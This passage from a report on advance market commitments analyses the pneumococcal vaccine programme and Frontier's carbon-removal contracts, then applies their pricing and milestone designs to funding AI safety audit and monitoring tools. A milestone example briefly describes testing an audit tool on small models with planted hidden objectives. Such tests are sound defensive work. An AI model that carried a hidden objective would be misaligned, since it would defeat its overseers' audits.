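Tying the fund to supply still produces less capacity than the donor would choose if it owned the factory. The donor pays the same rate for every unit of capacity, so it keeps the rate down to save money. A forcing contract, which pays the subsidy only if the manufacturer supplies a specified quantity, can raise capacity to the level the donor would choose. Kremer and colleagues compare it to the US government's 2020 deal with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine.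 But a manufacturer that falls slightly short may lose the whole subsidy.

In the model, a manufacturer with little bargaining power may build less if a temporary subsidy comes with a guaranteed right to sell than it would with the subsidy alone. If talks break down, the donor still benefits from doses the escrow account has already paid for, so it can bargain harder over the rest. However, the model assumes that demand is certain, so it leaves out the main reason a manufacturer would want a guarantee.

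### When the developer's costs are hidden

So far the donor has known what a dose costs to make. Kremer and colleagues also consider the case where only the manufacturer knows whether its unit cost is low or high. The donor then does best to offer two forcing contracts, each with its own quantity and fund, so that the manufacturer's choice reveals its cost.

A low-cost manufacturer may be tempted to choose the contract meant for a high-cost one. To discourage this, the donor makes the high-cost contract smaller than it would otherwise be. Let ν be the probability that the cost is low. The donor then orders from a high-cost manufacturer as though each dose cost more by

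βν/(1 − ν) × (high cost − low cost).

Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $1 or $3, and β is ¼. The donor adds 50 cents to the high-cost manufacturer's true cost, and so orders fewer doses. If the chance of a low cost is 80 per cent, the donor adds $2. It is more willing to give up doses if the cost is high, because it will probably save on payments to a low-cost manufacturer.

The donor needs this distortion only when the manufacturer's bargaining power is below a threshold. A low-cost manufacturer with strong bargaining power would earn a lot without a commitment, so the donor must match those earnings to get it to sign. With that offer, the manufacturer gains nothing by pretending to have high costs.

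The pneumococcal programme offered every manufacturer the same terms. According to Dalberg, the designers believed that one manufacturer's unit cost might be two-thirds lower than the other's, so any price that attracted both would be generous to the one with lower costs. Some designers would have preferred to negotiate separate contracts, but that would no longer have tested the idea of an open market commitment. It could also have led to accusations of favouritism, because one of the manufacturers was based in a donor country. The manufacturers feared breaking competition law if they helped set a shared price.

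### Products far from completion

A plain subsidy does not increase capacity, but it can still encourage invention, because a larger fund raises the total a developer can earn from a project. In the model, the developer goes ahead if its development cost is no more than π(Q) + βF, where π(Q) is its profit without a commitment, F is the size of the fund and β is the share of the subsidy's value that the developer keeps. If the development cost exceeds π(Q) by $10 million and β is ½, the fund must contain $20 million. The developer keeps only half of the subsidy's value because the donor uses its bargaining power to recover the other half through the price. This is a strong reason to fix the later price in the original contract.

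A donor that commits early may pay a smaller information rent. Kremer and colleagues find that this saving can exceed the cost of the additional research when the developer has little bargaining power.

The greater danger with a distant product is that the specification turns out to be wrong. Suppose a developer can skip the research and make a useless product that technically qualifies. The donor can't spend the escrowed money on anything else, so both sides gain if the donor approves the product and they share the fund. The developer would receive βF without doing the research, so the fund gives it no additional reason to do it.

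The small user payment mentioned earlier solves this problem in the model. No country will pay even a few cents for a useless vaccine, so the developer earns nothing unless it does the research. Kremer and colleagues call the payment a "kill switch". It can also stop spending on a good product that is no longer needed. Their example is a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease.

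The payment can also deter people from using a good product. The pneumococcal vaccine was close to completion and experts could already judge its quality, so a market test was less necessary. Kremer and colleagues calculate that abolishing the $0.20 copayment would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of doses by 0.2 per cent, or by 4.8 per cent if the donors had very good alternative uses for the money. India, by far the largest eligible country, did not introduce the vaccine until 2017, and then only in some states. A full programme there could have enlarged the market by 53 per cent. A 9 per cent chance that India would join if the vaccine were free would have been enough to justify dropping the copayment.

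### Was $3.50 too much?

The designers worried much more about offering too little than too much, because too low a price might leave children without the vaccine for years, while a price a dollar too high would waste donors' money.

Kremer and colleagues quantify this argument by comparing the actual price cap of $3.50 with a hypothetical $2. They estimate that each dose saves 0.063 disability-adjusted life years, or about 23 days of healthy life. If the donors' best alternative is a health programme that saves a year of healthy life for $1,638, each dose is worth about $103. The $1,638 was the average income per person in Gavi countries and the WHO's standard for a highly cost-effective treatment. At a price of $2, each dose would cost donors $3.55, including the average top-up and administration, less the copayment. The lower price would save $1.50 a dose but risk losing about $99.60 in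 net benefit.

The $2 price is better only if the chance that the manufacturers refuse it is below 1.50/99.60, or about 1.5 per cent. The paper's main text gives this threshold as 4 per cent, but the appendix table gives 1.5 per cent for the same standard. The table's thresholds range from 0.5 to 25.4 per cent. The highest applies if donors could save a year of healthy life elsewhere for only $150, which makes each dose worth about $9.50. The case for a high price therefore depends on how much better the vaccine is than the next best use of the money.

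The same rule applies to any purchase. The threshold is the saving from the lower price divided by the buyer's net gain if the developer accepts that price. In the earlier example, the buyer could offer $10 million or $6 million for a tool worth $13 million. The lower offer would save $4 million and give a net gain of $7 million, so the threshold was 57 per cent. The chance of refusal was only 50 per cent, so the lower offer was better for the buyer.

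The calculation assumes that too low a price would drive away both manufacturers for good. But a price of $2 might have driven away only one of them. The donors could also have started low and raised their offer, although the designers feared that the project would lose its political momentum if the first offer failed. However, the calculation also leaves out the possibility that a higher price leads manufacturers to build larger factories, which would strengthen the case for $3.50.

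The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and other critics argued that the designers lacked cost data and paid too much. Dalberg confirms that the designers had no access to the manufacturers' accounts, and its modelling gives some support to the complaint about price. It estimates that manufacturers needed an annual return of 10 to 20 per cent to take part, and that they earned at least that much in most scenarios. A manufacturer with a unit cost of $1.50 could have reached this range at the $3.50 tail price, without any top-up, if it sold about 750 million doses.

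But without the top-up, a manufacturer with a unit cost of $3 would have needed a price of $4 and an investment of no more than $150 million. Dalberg estimates that even with the top-up and the $3.50 tail price, such a manufacturer had only a 60 per cent chance of breaking even at a 10 per cent discount rate. The $3.50 price was therefore reasonable if the donors needed both manufacturers. Dalberg estimates that requiring both raised the tail price by 30 to 40 per cent, which implies that a single supplier might have accepted about $2.50 to $2.70. The extra money bought protection against a factory shutdown and dependence on one company. A former Médecins Sans Frontières employee told Dalberg that it was acceptable for the more efficient manufacturer to profit, as long as competition eventually brought the price down.

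Kremer and colleagues reply that the critics should compare the price with the firm's reservation price rather than its production cost. The reservation price may be higher because the top-up might not cover the whole cost of a factory, and because a low price for Gavi could lead richer countries to demand a discount too. Dalberg calculates that if Pfizer had lost 2.5 per cent of its pricing power elsewhere, it would have lost about $750 million over ten years, enough to wipe out its profit from the programme. Latin American countries in a joint purchasing scheme had a contractual right to the lowest price, and did not formally waive it for this vaccine until August 2011.

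The reply shows only that $3.50 could have been necessary. The feared discounts in rich countries did not appear, and Pfizer raised its US price by 11 per cent between 2010 and 2012. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one of the two manufacturers would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the programme as prices fell. Their staying is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that has already built its factory will accept any price that covers its remaining costs, even one too low to have justified building the factory.

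### What the programme achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had received the vaccine, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses. By 2018, nearly half of the children in eligible countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, the vaccine cost about $83 per year of healthy life saved.

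These results show that the vaccine was a good purchase, but not what the commitment added. Both vaccines were already in late-stage trials, and Gavi might have bought them anyway. GSK began planning a large vaccine plant in Singapore in 2004, before the commitment existed, but Pfizer told Dalberg that the commitment had influenced its plans. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. They argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding it up would have made the commitment worthwhile.

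Their best evidence is a comparison of the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance market commitment. Its coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster, and its shortages were less severe. If its coverage had caught up only as fast as that of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

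This is one comparison between two different products, so it can't separate the effect of the commitment from differences in the diseases, the manufacturers or the countries' priorities. Kremer and colleagues considered six vaccines and rejected four as poor matches. They left out a fifth, against human papillomavirus, because countries give it to older children, though they expected it to make the commitment look even better. In 2012 Gavi and its partners also gave GSK large purchase guarantees for the rotavirus vaccine in return for a much lower price, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of commitment.

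Tail prices fell over the decade:

| Year | GSK | Pfizer | Serum Institute of India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $3.50 | $3.50 | |
| 2015 | $3.50, or $3.40 on its newest contract | $3.30 | |
| 2017 | $3.05 | $3.05 | |
| 2019 | $3.05 | $2.90 | |
| 2020 | $3.05 | $2.90 | $2.00 |

From 2017, Pfizer's prices in the table apply only to four-dose vials. Prices began falling in 2013, with the help of Gavi's guarantee to Pfizer, and pressure from buyers and campaigners may also have contributed. Some of Dalberg's interviewees had expected prices to fall only when a third manufacturer arrived, probably around 2017. The third manufacturer did not sign until June 2020.

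UNICEF had reserved part of the fund for later entrants, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter, although the institute also received grants. Its contract covers only 100 million of the 1.75 billion doses that Gavi had contracted by then, so most of the benefit of its $2 price would have to come from doses sold outside the programme or after it ended. Holding money back meant awarding contracts more slowly, and Kremer and colleagues think that faster awards might have saved more lives. If nobody has invented the product yet, reserving money for later entrants also reduces the reward for being first.

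### What changes for software

Tying the fund to supply makes less sense for a software tool, because extra capacity costs its developer so little. If the buyer divided the fund according to promised supply, the largest share would go to whichever developer promised the most. The buyer should instead make the fund large enough to cover development cost and the risk of failure, and release the money as people use the tool. A plain subsidy, which Kremer and colleagues reject for a nearly finished vaccine, suits this purpose.

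However, paying a large top-up on a cheap product creates a new risk. Suppose each use of a monitoring tool costs the developer $100, the user pays $200 and the fund adds $5,000. The developer could secretly refund the user's $200, run the tool on anything and make a profit of $4,900 each time. A vaccine dose is harder to abuse this way because someone has to store and inject it. The contract for a software tool should therefore ban rebates and limit the number of paid uses for each AI model or product.

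The user's payment is also a weaker test of usefulness for AI safety tools than for vaccines. A health ministry wants a vaccine that works, but an AI company may prefer an audit that finds nothing. It might pay for a useless tool and refuse a good one that could delay a product launch. The payment is more informative if it comes from someone who loses money when the tool misses a problem, such as an insurer or a business that relies on the AI system.

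The argument for overpaying may not apply to AI safety tools either. Donors had years of medical data from which to estimate that a vaccine dose was worth almost thirty times its price, but no comparable estimate exists for these tools. A generous price is easy to defend if a tool would prevent a disaster that nothing else could, but the buyer can reasonably make a low offer and risk refusal if the tool is slightly better than a free alternative.

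The largest difference between vaccines and software is upkeep. A vaccine manufacturer can follow much the same process for ten years, so a tail price close to unit cost is enough to keep it supplying. A software developer also has to pay for upkeep, however many customers it has. Suppose upkeep costs $600,000 a year. With 30 customers, each must pay $20,000 a year on top of unit cost; with six, each must pay $100,000. If the tail price were based on 30 customers and demand fell, the developer would lose money, and the top-up would no longer be available to cover the loss. The developer could then stop updating the tool while still keeping its promise to supply it.

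The contract could deal with this by setting a separate payment for upkeep. The buyer would pay the tail price for each use, plus a fixed annual fee for as long as the tool kept passing a test on current models. The buyer would carry part of the demand risk, because the fee would be the same however many people used the tool. Ten years is also a long time to promise updates for AI systems that nobody can describe yet. A shorter contract with an option to renew would reduce that risk for the developer, but would let it raise the price at renewal. To limit this, the buyer could require the developer to deposit its source code with a third party, which would release it if the developer stopped supplying the tool on the agreed terms. Another team could then take over the upkeep, although it would need time to learn how the tool works.

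## Setting a price that falls over the contract

The pneumococcal contracts included a single price cut, from $7 to $3.50 a dose, when a manufacturer's top-up ran out. A buyer that expects costs to keep falling can instead set a lower price for each later year in the first contract. Frontier, the group of carbon removal buyers led by Stripe, has done this in at least two purchases.

Frontier spends most of its money through offtake agreements with individual companies, although it calls itself an advance market commitment. Its *Offtake agreement template* (2025) has a table with a column for each contract year, where the parties fill in how many tons of carbon dioxide the developer should remove that year and the price per ton. The buyer pays each year's price for the tons delivered that year.

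Bebbington (2024), in *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template*, calls this a fixed price. The term still fits when the price declines, because the two sides agree on each year's price at signing. Those prices do not change if the developer's costs turn out higher or lower than expected.

### The Charm contract

Frontier's first offtake agreement was with Charm Industrial, which turns crop and forest waste into an oil and injects it underground. Frontier (2023) announced that its buyers would pay $53 million for 112,000 tons between 2024 and 2030. That averages $473 a ton, including the cost of measuring and verifying what Charm stores. The price falls by at least 37 per cent over the seven years, and could fall by as much as 75 per cent, depending on how fast Charm grows and whether governments expand their incentives.

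Frontier did not announce the yearly prices, but the totals narrow them down. The table assumes that the price falls 37 per cent in equal annual steps.

| Assumed deliveries | 2024 price | 2030 price |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tons every year | $581 | $366 |
| 4,000 tons in 2024, rising by 4,000 each year | $628 | $396 |

The second row has a higher starting price because Charm would deliver most of its tons in the cheaper years. Both starting prices are close to the $600 a ton that Stripe paid Charm in 2020, according to Trellis' *carbon removal startup lands 53 million contract*.

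Only the 37 per cent reduction is certain, and the announcement gave no formula for the extra reduction. If the price started at $581 and fell by 75 per cent, it would end at $145. With equal yearly deliveries, Charm would then receive about $41 million instead of $53 million, though government incentives might make up the difference.

### Falling prices and options on later output

CarbonCapture, which pulls carbon dioxide out of the air with solid filters, has a similar contract. Frontier (2023) announced a price that would fall steadily, by at least 46 per cent, over an agreement running to 2028. The Payne Institute's *DAC's Recent Cost Curve Signals* used the totals to estimate a price of $600 to $650 a ton in 2024 and $325 to $350 in 2028.

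Frontier announced a purchase from Heirloom, which captures carbon dioxide with limestone, on the same day. Frontier and Heirloom both reported that the buyers received options to buy more tons from Heirloom's future projects at lower prices, but Frontier published no falling price for the contract itself. Frontier (2024) announced similar options with Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste underground.

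Other announcements give only a total price and quantity, including those for the contracts with CO280 and CREW Carbon (Frontier, 2024), Arbor (Frontier, July 2025) and NULIFE (Frontier, December 2025). The averages in the table are the total price divided by the total quantity.

| Developer | Delivery period | Average price per ton | What Frontier announced about later prices |
|---|---|---|---|
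| Charm | 2024–2030 | $473 | Fall of at least 37 per cent |
| CarbonCapture | To 2028 | $440 | Fall of at least 46 per cent |
| Heirloom | To 2030 | $989 | Options on later projects at lower prices |
| Vaulted Deep | 2024–2027 | $382 | Options on later projects at lower prices |
| Stockholm Exergi | 2028–2030 | Open at signing | Price to follow a subsidy auction |
| CO280 | 2028–2030 | $214 | Nothing |
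| CREW Carbon | 2025–2030 | $447 | Nothing |
| Arbor | 2028–2030 | $353 | Nothing |
| NULIFE | 2026–2030 | $362 | Nothing |

Some of the contracts in the last four rows may also have falling prices, since the template allows a different price each year.

An option puts less pressure on the developer than a schedule does. Charm has promised to sell at a lower price in 2030 whether or not its costs fall. Heirloom's buyers can buy cheaper tons from a later project, but only if Heirloom builds one. The option also commits the buyers to less, because they can decline it. It is a reasonable choice when neither side can forecast costs well, provided the contract states the later price. Under the template, the developer names the price for output from new projects, so the buyer gets an early chance to buy but no guaranteed discount.

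The Stockholm Exergi contract left even the first price open. Exergi is adding carbon capture to a plant that burns wood waste to heat homes. When it signed, it was hoping to win a Swedish government subsidy at auction. Frontier (2024) committed its buyers to spending $48.6 million but postponed setting the price and quantity until after the auction, so that a bigger subsidy could get them a lower price and more tons for the same money. A buyer of safety tools could also postpone setting the price and quantity if a government grant might soon cover part of the development cost.

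### How the contract divides the risks

The template uses a take-and-pay rule, which leaves the demand risk with the buyer up to the agreed quantity. Bebbington wanted lenders to be able to finance a new plant without worrying about whether anyone would buy its output. In her view, such contracts could remove market risk entirely if they covered all the plant's output. The lenders and the developer still carry the risk that the technology fails. To reassure lenders, the template also gives the buyer only a few grounds for ending the contract.

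Before it can deliver anything, the developer must propose a measurement method that the buyer accepts, find an approved organisation to issue the credits, and have an independent expert confirm that its yearly targets are feasible. The parties can add conditions for a particular project, such as a site permit or a technical test. All these conditions resemble development milestones, but the buyer pays nothing when the developer meets them.

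A developer that misses the target date for these conditions gets one automatic extension of up to six months if it explains the delay in writing. A developer that has to build a plant gets a similar extension of the deadline for starting operations. A longer extension needs the buyer's consent.

If the project then produces less than planned, the developer divides the output among its customers in proportion to their orders. The buyer can end the contract because of the shortfall alone only if deliveries drop below a minimum quantity. The parties can set this minimum as a percentage of the total order that must be delivered within the first two years, or as a number of tons for each of the first three years.

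The template contains no preset damages for delays or shortfalls. Bebbington explains that some new technologies are bound to fail and that large penalties would discourage people from trying. She adds that a buyer loses very little when carbon removal arrives late. That last reason does not apply to AI safety tools, because an audit tool matters most before a dangerous model goes into use. A safety buyer therefore has more reason than Frontier to penalize delay.

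The buyer reimburses the developer for the documented costs of verifying and registering the tons, up to a yearly cap, even in a year with few deliveries. The developer pays anything above the cap and pays the independent expert. If the buyer of a safety tool paid for most of the testing, the developer would have less reason to push for the cheapest test.

The terms for changing the measurement rules are less generous to the developer. Both sides must agree to a change, unless the organisation that issues the credits recommends it and the buyer approves. The developer then pays the cost of complying, and Bebbington notes that the contract does not provide for adjusting the price or quantity. This could be a heavy burden for the developer of a safety tool, because the tests may need revising with every generation of models. A developer that faces lower prices every year and harder tests at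 its own expense will ask for a high price at the start.

The schedule sets a maximum price. If the developer sells to another customer for less, the first buyer's price automatically falls to match in the years that the other contract covers. Lower prices for customers that order much more don't trigger this rule, and the parties can agree to remove it once the developer has raised the money to build.

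This clause protects the buyer's budget but can discourage wider use. Suppose the buyer of the hypothetical audit tool has ordered 100 audits at $105,000 each, and a small AI company offers $60,000 each for 20 more. Each audit costs $20,000 to run, so the extra sale would earn the developer $800,000. But the clause would require the developer to match the lower price on the first 100 audits, which would cost it $4.5 million. The developer would refuse the sale, and 20 worthwhile audits would not happen. A buyer whose purpose is public safety should leave this clause out or exempt small customers from it.

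The buyer also gets the first chance to buy a share of any extra output, at no more than that year's contract price, and a share of the output of the developer's later projects. The developer must return to the buyer before offering those tons to anyone else on better terms. Bebbington presents this as a reward for buying early, when tons are expensive.

Contracts like these take time to negotiate. Buyers, suppliers and investors added provisions for every possible problem to Frontier's first version, until it was so dense that people began to find it intimidating. One lawyer then simplified it, which Bebbington says cut negotiations from six months to two.

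### Reasons for a falling price

The usual justification for a falling price is a learning curve. In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs C, unit x costs C × x^(−b), where b measures how fast the producer learns. Each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cut is about 20 per cent, so a cost of $100 falls to about $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

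The Charm contract illustrates how quickly a supplier's costs must fall to keep up with such a schedule. Charm had delivered 6,160 tons when Frontier announced the deal, so another 112,000 tons would multiply its total by about nineteen, or a little over four doublings. Its costs would have to fall by about 10 per cent with each doubling to match the 37 per cent price cut, and by about 28 per cent to match a 75 per cent cut. Sales to other customers would also add to Charm's total, so the required rates would be lower.

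Costs can also fall because a larger plant spreads its fixed costs over more output, or because better parts become available. Heirloom relies on scale and efficient operation. CarbonCapture designed its machines so that it could replace the filter material in existing units whenever a better one appeared.

Developers' own forecasts are a weak basis for a schedule. Heirloom more than halved its price between 2021 and 2023, and in 2023 it projected a further 70 per cent fall by 2030, which would reduce the contract's average price of $989 a ton to about $297. Heirloom was therefore hoping to reach within seven years the $200 to $300 a ton that Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) projects for this kind of technology operating at enormous scale, with the potential to remove more than ten billion tons a year.

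Apart from costs, a buyer can have reason to pay more for early units because they may be worth more. COVID-19 vaccines are the clearest case. The estimate mentioned earlier, that production capacity was worth $5,800 per course to the world, presumably reflects the value of ending a pandemic sooner. The same course delivered two years later would have been worth far less. A buyer in that position should be willing to pay a premium for speed, which a price that falls over time provides.

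The premium should depend on how much delay costs the buyer. Suppose each month of delay makes a tool worth $150,000 less to the buyer. If the total payment also drops by $150,000 a month, the developer will spend up to that amount to finish a month sooner, which is as much as the buyer would want it to spend. If the payment drops by $500,000 a month, the developer may waste money on speed or submit the tool before it is ready. The buyer needs a demanding acceptance test in either case, because a payment that falls over time gives the developer a reason to sacrifice quality for speed.

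### Dates or quantities

The parties can tie the price decline to the calendar or to the number of units the developer has delivered. The developer earns the same amount either way if deliveries are on schedule, but a delay can lower the price of the late units only if the decline is tied to the calendar.

Suppose the developer of the audit tool agrees to supply 25 audits a year for four years. The first 25 cost $135,000 each, and the price drops by $20,000 a year, to $75,000 in the fourth year. The average is $105,000, as in the earlier example, and the developer spends $8 million to build the tool and $2 million to run the audits, for a total of $10 million. Now suppose the tool is a year late and the buyer extends the contract by a year. If the price is tied to dates, it keeps falling, to $55,000 in the fifth year.

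| Outcome | Developer receives | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| On time, either version | $10.5 million | $0.5 million profit |
| One year late, price tied to dates | $8.5 million | $1.5 million loss |
| One year late, price tied to quantity | $10.5 million | $0.5 million profit |

A price tied to dates makes the developer pay $2 million for a year's delay. This works well if the delay costs the buyer about as much and the developer could have prevented it. But the late developer has also had no practice, so its unit cost has not fallen, while the price has. A price tied to quantity avoids this problem, but it gives the developer little reason to hurry, apart from receiving its money sooner.

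The template sets a separate price for each contract year. A ton counts as delivered only after verification and registration, and the template allows no deliveries after 1 December in any year. A developer that removes carbon in November but waits two months for these steps would receive the next year's price. On the estimated Charm schedule, that would cost it about $36 to $39 a ton. If the buyer wants to reward speed without punishing the developer for someone else's delay, the price should depend on when the developer submits the work for testing.

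The contract also has to define when the first year begins. If the schedule uses calendar years, a developer that starts late misses the highest prices. If the years run from the start of operation, the whole schedule shifts with the delay.

Quantity is the better basis for price cuts when the developer's costs fall with practice. Dates suit costs that fall for outside reasons, such as cheaper components, because those savings arrive whether or not the developer has sold anything. A buyer that expects practice to lower costs but also cares about speed could tie the unit price to quantity and deduct a separate sum for each month the first delivery is late. Both sides could then see how much of a price cut was for learning and how much was for lateness.

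### When costs fall more slowly than the price

The estimated Charm schedule with equal deliveries falls from $581 to $366 a ton. Suppose Charm's costs start at $550 a ton and fall by only 20 per cent, to $440 (these costs are invented). Charm would earn a small profit in 2024 and 2025, begin losing money in 2026, and lose $74 on every ton by 2030. If it delivered everything, it would lose $2.4 million over the contract. If it stopped after two years, it would keep a profit of about $700,000.

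The more of the cost Charm has already paid, the weaker the temptation. If $100 of the $440 went on equipment that it could not resell, delivering a ton in 2030 would cost only another $340, and Charm would do better to keep delivering at $366.

The template does not help a developer in this position. Its force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an unforeseeable event, excludes changes in economic or market conditions. The developer can ask the buyer to renegotiate, but the buyer can refuse.

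The buyer is not well protected either. The minimum quantity covers only the first two or three years, when the price is highest. A developer whose output falls later must explain the shortfall and make reasonable efforts to fix it, but owes no preset damages. If the developer deliberately stopped work, the buyer could probably treat that as a breach and end the contract. By then the buyer would have paid for the expensive tons and lost the cheaper ones that were meant to bring down the average price.

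One clause discourages a developer from failing on purpose to sell elsewhere at a higher price. If the buyer ends the contract because of a missed start date or minimum quantity, for the next 18 months the developer must offer the buyer a share of the project's output at no more than the contract price before selling to anyone else. The clause works only if the developer is still producing.

A buyer can reduce the danger by making the price fall more slowly than it expects costs to fall. It could also add a minimum quantity for the later years, or hold back part of the early payments until the developer has delivered some of the cheaper units. But a high early price is mainly useful because it helps the developer recover its investment, and holding money back would weaken that benefit.

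### What Frontier has received

Frontier's *Progress*, a running tally last updated in October 2026, shows contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons. Developers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 per cent, more than two-thirds of it since November 2025.

The other 95 per cent is not a measure of failure, partly because CO280, Arbor and Exergi do not have to deliver anything until 2028. Some work also takes a long time to count. According to Frontier's *annual update 2024*, the company Lithos spread 300,000 tons of crushed rock on fields that year. It could deliver 75,000 tons of removal as a result, but only after the rock had weathered and the company had sampled the soil.

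Some deliveries are late, however. Vaulted Deep planned to deliver 18,321 tons to Frontier's buyers in 2024. Frontier (2026) reported in a letter to its buyers that deliveries in 2025 were 2.3 times those in 2024, and it later put the 2025 figure at about 23,000 tons. All developers together therefore delivered only about 10,000 tons in 2024, so Vaulted must have missed its plan. In the letter, Frontier blames delays in verification, equipment that was hard to keep running at larger scale, and long waits for underground storage.

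Frontier warns that some deliveries will probably be late and others may never happen. The totals do not show how many tons were due by October 2026, so they cannot distinguish late deliveries from failed ones. Except for the smaller purchases that Frontier prepays, the buyers owe nothing for tons that never arrive, but they cannot safely spend the money elsewhere while the contract lasts.

The strongest sign of progress is that in 2025 Frontier's developers started building plants able to remove 1.4 million tons a year, up from about 600,000 in 2024. These plants may not work, and some might have been built without Frontier. In an anonymous survey sent to the 44 companies in Frontier's portfolio, 97 per cent of founders said that Frontier had sped up their company. Founders are well placed to know this, but they have an interest in the programme's survival.

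An outsider can't tell from the totals whether learning has made carbon removal cheaper. Tons contracted before November 2025 cost an average of $363, while the net additions since then cost $415. The average probably rose because Frontier keeps adding new technologies to the mix that start out expensive. For example, Frontier's list of articles, *Writing*, records an October 2026 deal with the company 44.01 at about $559 a ton, the portfolio's first offtake agreement for in-situ mineralization. To test the Charm or CarbonCapture schedule, an outsider would need that company's costs for each year.

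In June 2026 Frontier announced another $915 million, bringing its total to $1.8 billion. It plans about ten to fifteen large purchases under contracts lasting eight to ten years, some running as late as 2040. These are longer than the Charm contract, which covers seven years of deliveries, and the Vaulted contract, which covers four. Frontier wants the new contracts to help finance full-sized commercial plants, and it will favour places where it expects government policy to pay for carbon removal by the time the contracts expire.

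Longer contracts give a developer more time to repay its investment, but the parties must forecast costs much further ahead. Frontier's own projections are wide. It expects adding alkaline material to the sea to cost between $70 and $200 a ton at large scale. Its January letter described a path to less than $80 a ton for another method, leaving piles of ground rock to absorb carbon dioxide, but its June announcement gave $80 to $120.

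### Whether safety tools have a learning curve

Charm can learn from repetition because each ton is much like the last, but safety audits are less repetitive. No one appears to have published one team's costs over a long series of audits of advanced models, so any learning rate for audits is a guess.

Even a good rate would save little. The hypothetical audit costs $20,000, of which $15,000 is expert time and $5,000 is computing. Suppose expert time falls by 20 per cent each time the number of audits doubles. The number doubles twice between the 25th audit and the 100th, so the cost of expert time falls to $9,600, a saving of $5,400 per audit. If computing costs triple over the same period, which is the low end of the annual increase estimated earlier for the best models, they rise to $15,000. The 100th audit then costs $24,600, which is $4,600 more than the 25th.

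New models can also make old experience less useful. A team that had become quick at running METR's time-horizon tasks would have had to learn something new to get a usable result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A falling price can still make sense for audit software because most of the price repays development, and each sale reduces what remains to be repaid. In the four-year example, the first 25 audits bring in about $2.9 million more than they cost to run, and the last 25 about $1.4 million. The developer gets much of its money back early, and the buyer gets a lower price later. The vaccine programme achieved the same thing with a single drop to its tail price.

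Under this schedule, the developer would keep supplying audits even if practice did not lower its costs, because the final price of $75,000 is far above the unit cost of $20,000. The schedule would fail only if unit costs rose sharply. In the worst case considered earlier, an eighteenfold rise in computing costs, each audit would cost $105,000 to run, and the developer would lose money on every audit from the third year on.

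Monitoring software may suit a price tied to dates. If a fixed level of ability is enough to screen another model's actions, the developer can switch to a cheaper screening model of equal quality whenever one appears, much as CarbonCapture replaces its filters. The saving comes from the wider market rather than from the developer's own practice. The contract should then define the level of ability.

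A device that restricts what a data centre can run is the closest match to Charm. A factory would make many identical units and could get better at making them, so a price tied to quantity is plausible, at least until a new generation of chips requires a redesign.

Before agreeing to a price schedule, a buyer can look for a learning curve by paying for eight pilot audits of similar models and comparing the hours spent on the first, second, fourth and eighth. At $20,000 each, the pilots would cost $160,000. Eight audits are too few to measure the learning rate precisely, and a developer that knows the purpose of the pilots has a reason to work slowly on the last ones. But if an honest team takes as long on the eighth audit as on the first, the buyer should not count on practice to bring the price down.

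## Setting milestone payments

Under a falling price schedule, the developer receives nothing until it has a working product to deliver. Milestone payments start earlier, so the developer needs less money of its own, and the buyer can stop paying if a step fails.

### Dividing the project into steps

A step should have its own payment if the buyer can learn from its result whether the rest of the project is likely to work. For a tool that audits AI models for hidden objectives, the developer might first find a method that works on small models, then build a prototype that works on a large one, and then finish a tool that other people can run. The developer also needs to write a project plan, but the buyer learns little from it about whether the tool will work.

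The contract has to define what counts as proof. For the first step, the buyer's testers could train a set of small models, plant a hidden objective in some of them, and ask the developer to identify those models. The contract would specify the pass mark, the computing budget, the deadline, the number of attempts and who runs the test. The developer should not see the test models beforehand. Frontier's contracts also require developers to meet conditions before delivery, but meeting them does not trigger a payment.

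The right number of milestones depends on the project. Dunn (2019), in *Milestone Payments*, an article hosted on the website of the US health research agency ARPA-H, warns that too few can leave the developer short of cash and the buyer with too little information about progress, while too many create paperwork. On one project with several companies, the government's manager wanted the smaller ones to be paid on time, so the contract tied milestones to each company's tasks. The manager then spent an inordinate amount of time approving payments.

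### How much to pay for each step

Suppose an audit tool would be worth $30 million to the buyer, but the developer may fail at any of the three steps. On average, the developer breaks even on a step if the payment equals the step's cost divided by its chance of success.

| Step | Cost | Chance of success | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a method | $3 million | 50% | $6 million |
| Build a prototype | $2 million | 80% | $2.5 million |
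| Finish the tool | $3 million | 90% | $3.3 million |

The chance that all three steps succeed is 36 per cent. The developer will spend $5.2 million on average, not the full $8 million, because it often fails before reaching the later steps.

Before each step, the developer also considers what it could earn from later steps. Let c be the cost of the step, p its chance of success, m the payment if it succeeds, and V the profit the developer expects from the remaining steps. Continuing makes financial sense if p(m + V) is at least c. The next table applies this rule to three payment schedules.

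| Schedule | Method | Prototype | Finished tool | Developer's choice after finding a method | Own money it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million | Stop | $3 million |
| Balanced | $6 million | $3 million | $4 million | Continue | $3 million |
| Late | Nothing | Nothing | $16 million | Continue | $8 million |

Under the early schedule, a developer that cares only about money would not finish the tool, because finishing costs $3 million and offers a 90 per cent chance of receiving $1 million. It would not build the prototype either, because that costs $2 million for an 80 per cent chance of receiving $2 million. It therefore stops once it has found a method, with a profit of $5 million. The buyer has paid $8 million for the method and has no tool.

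The late schedule gives the developer a strong reason to continue, but the developer has to finance the whole project and has a 64 per cent chance of losing what it spends. The buyer doesn't save money by paying late. Under the late schedule it pays $16 million only if the tool works, so its average payment is about $5.8 million, compared with $5.6 million under the balanced schedule. The balanced schedule is therefore better for a small developer that cannot raise $8 million.

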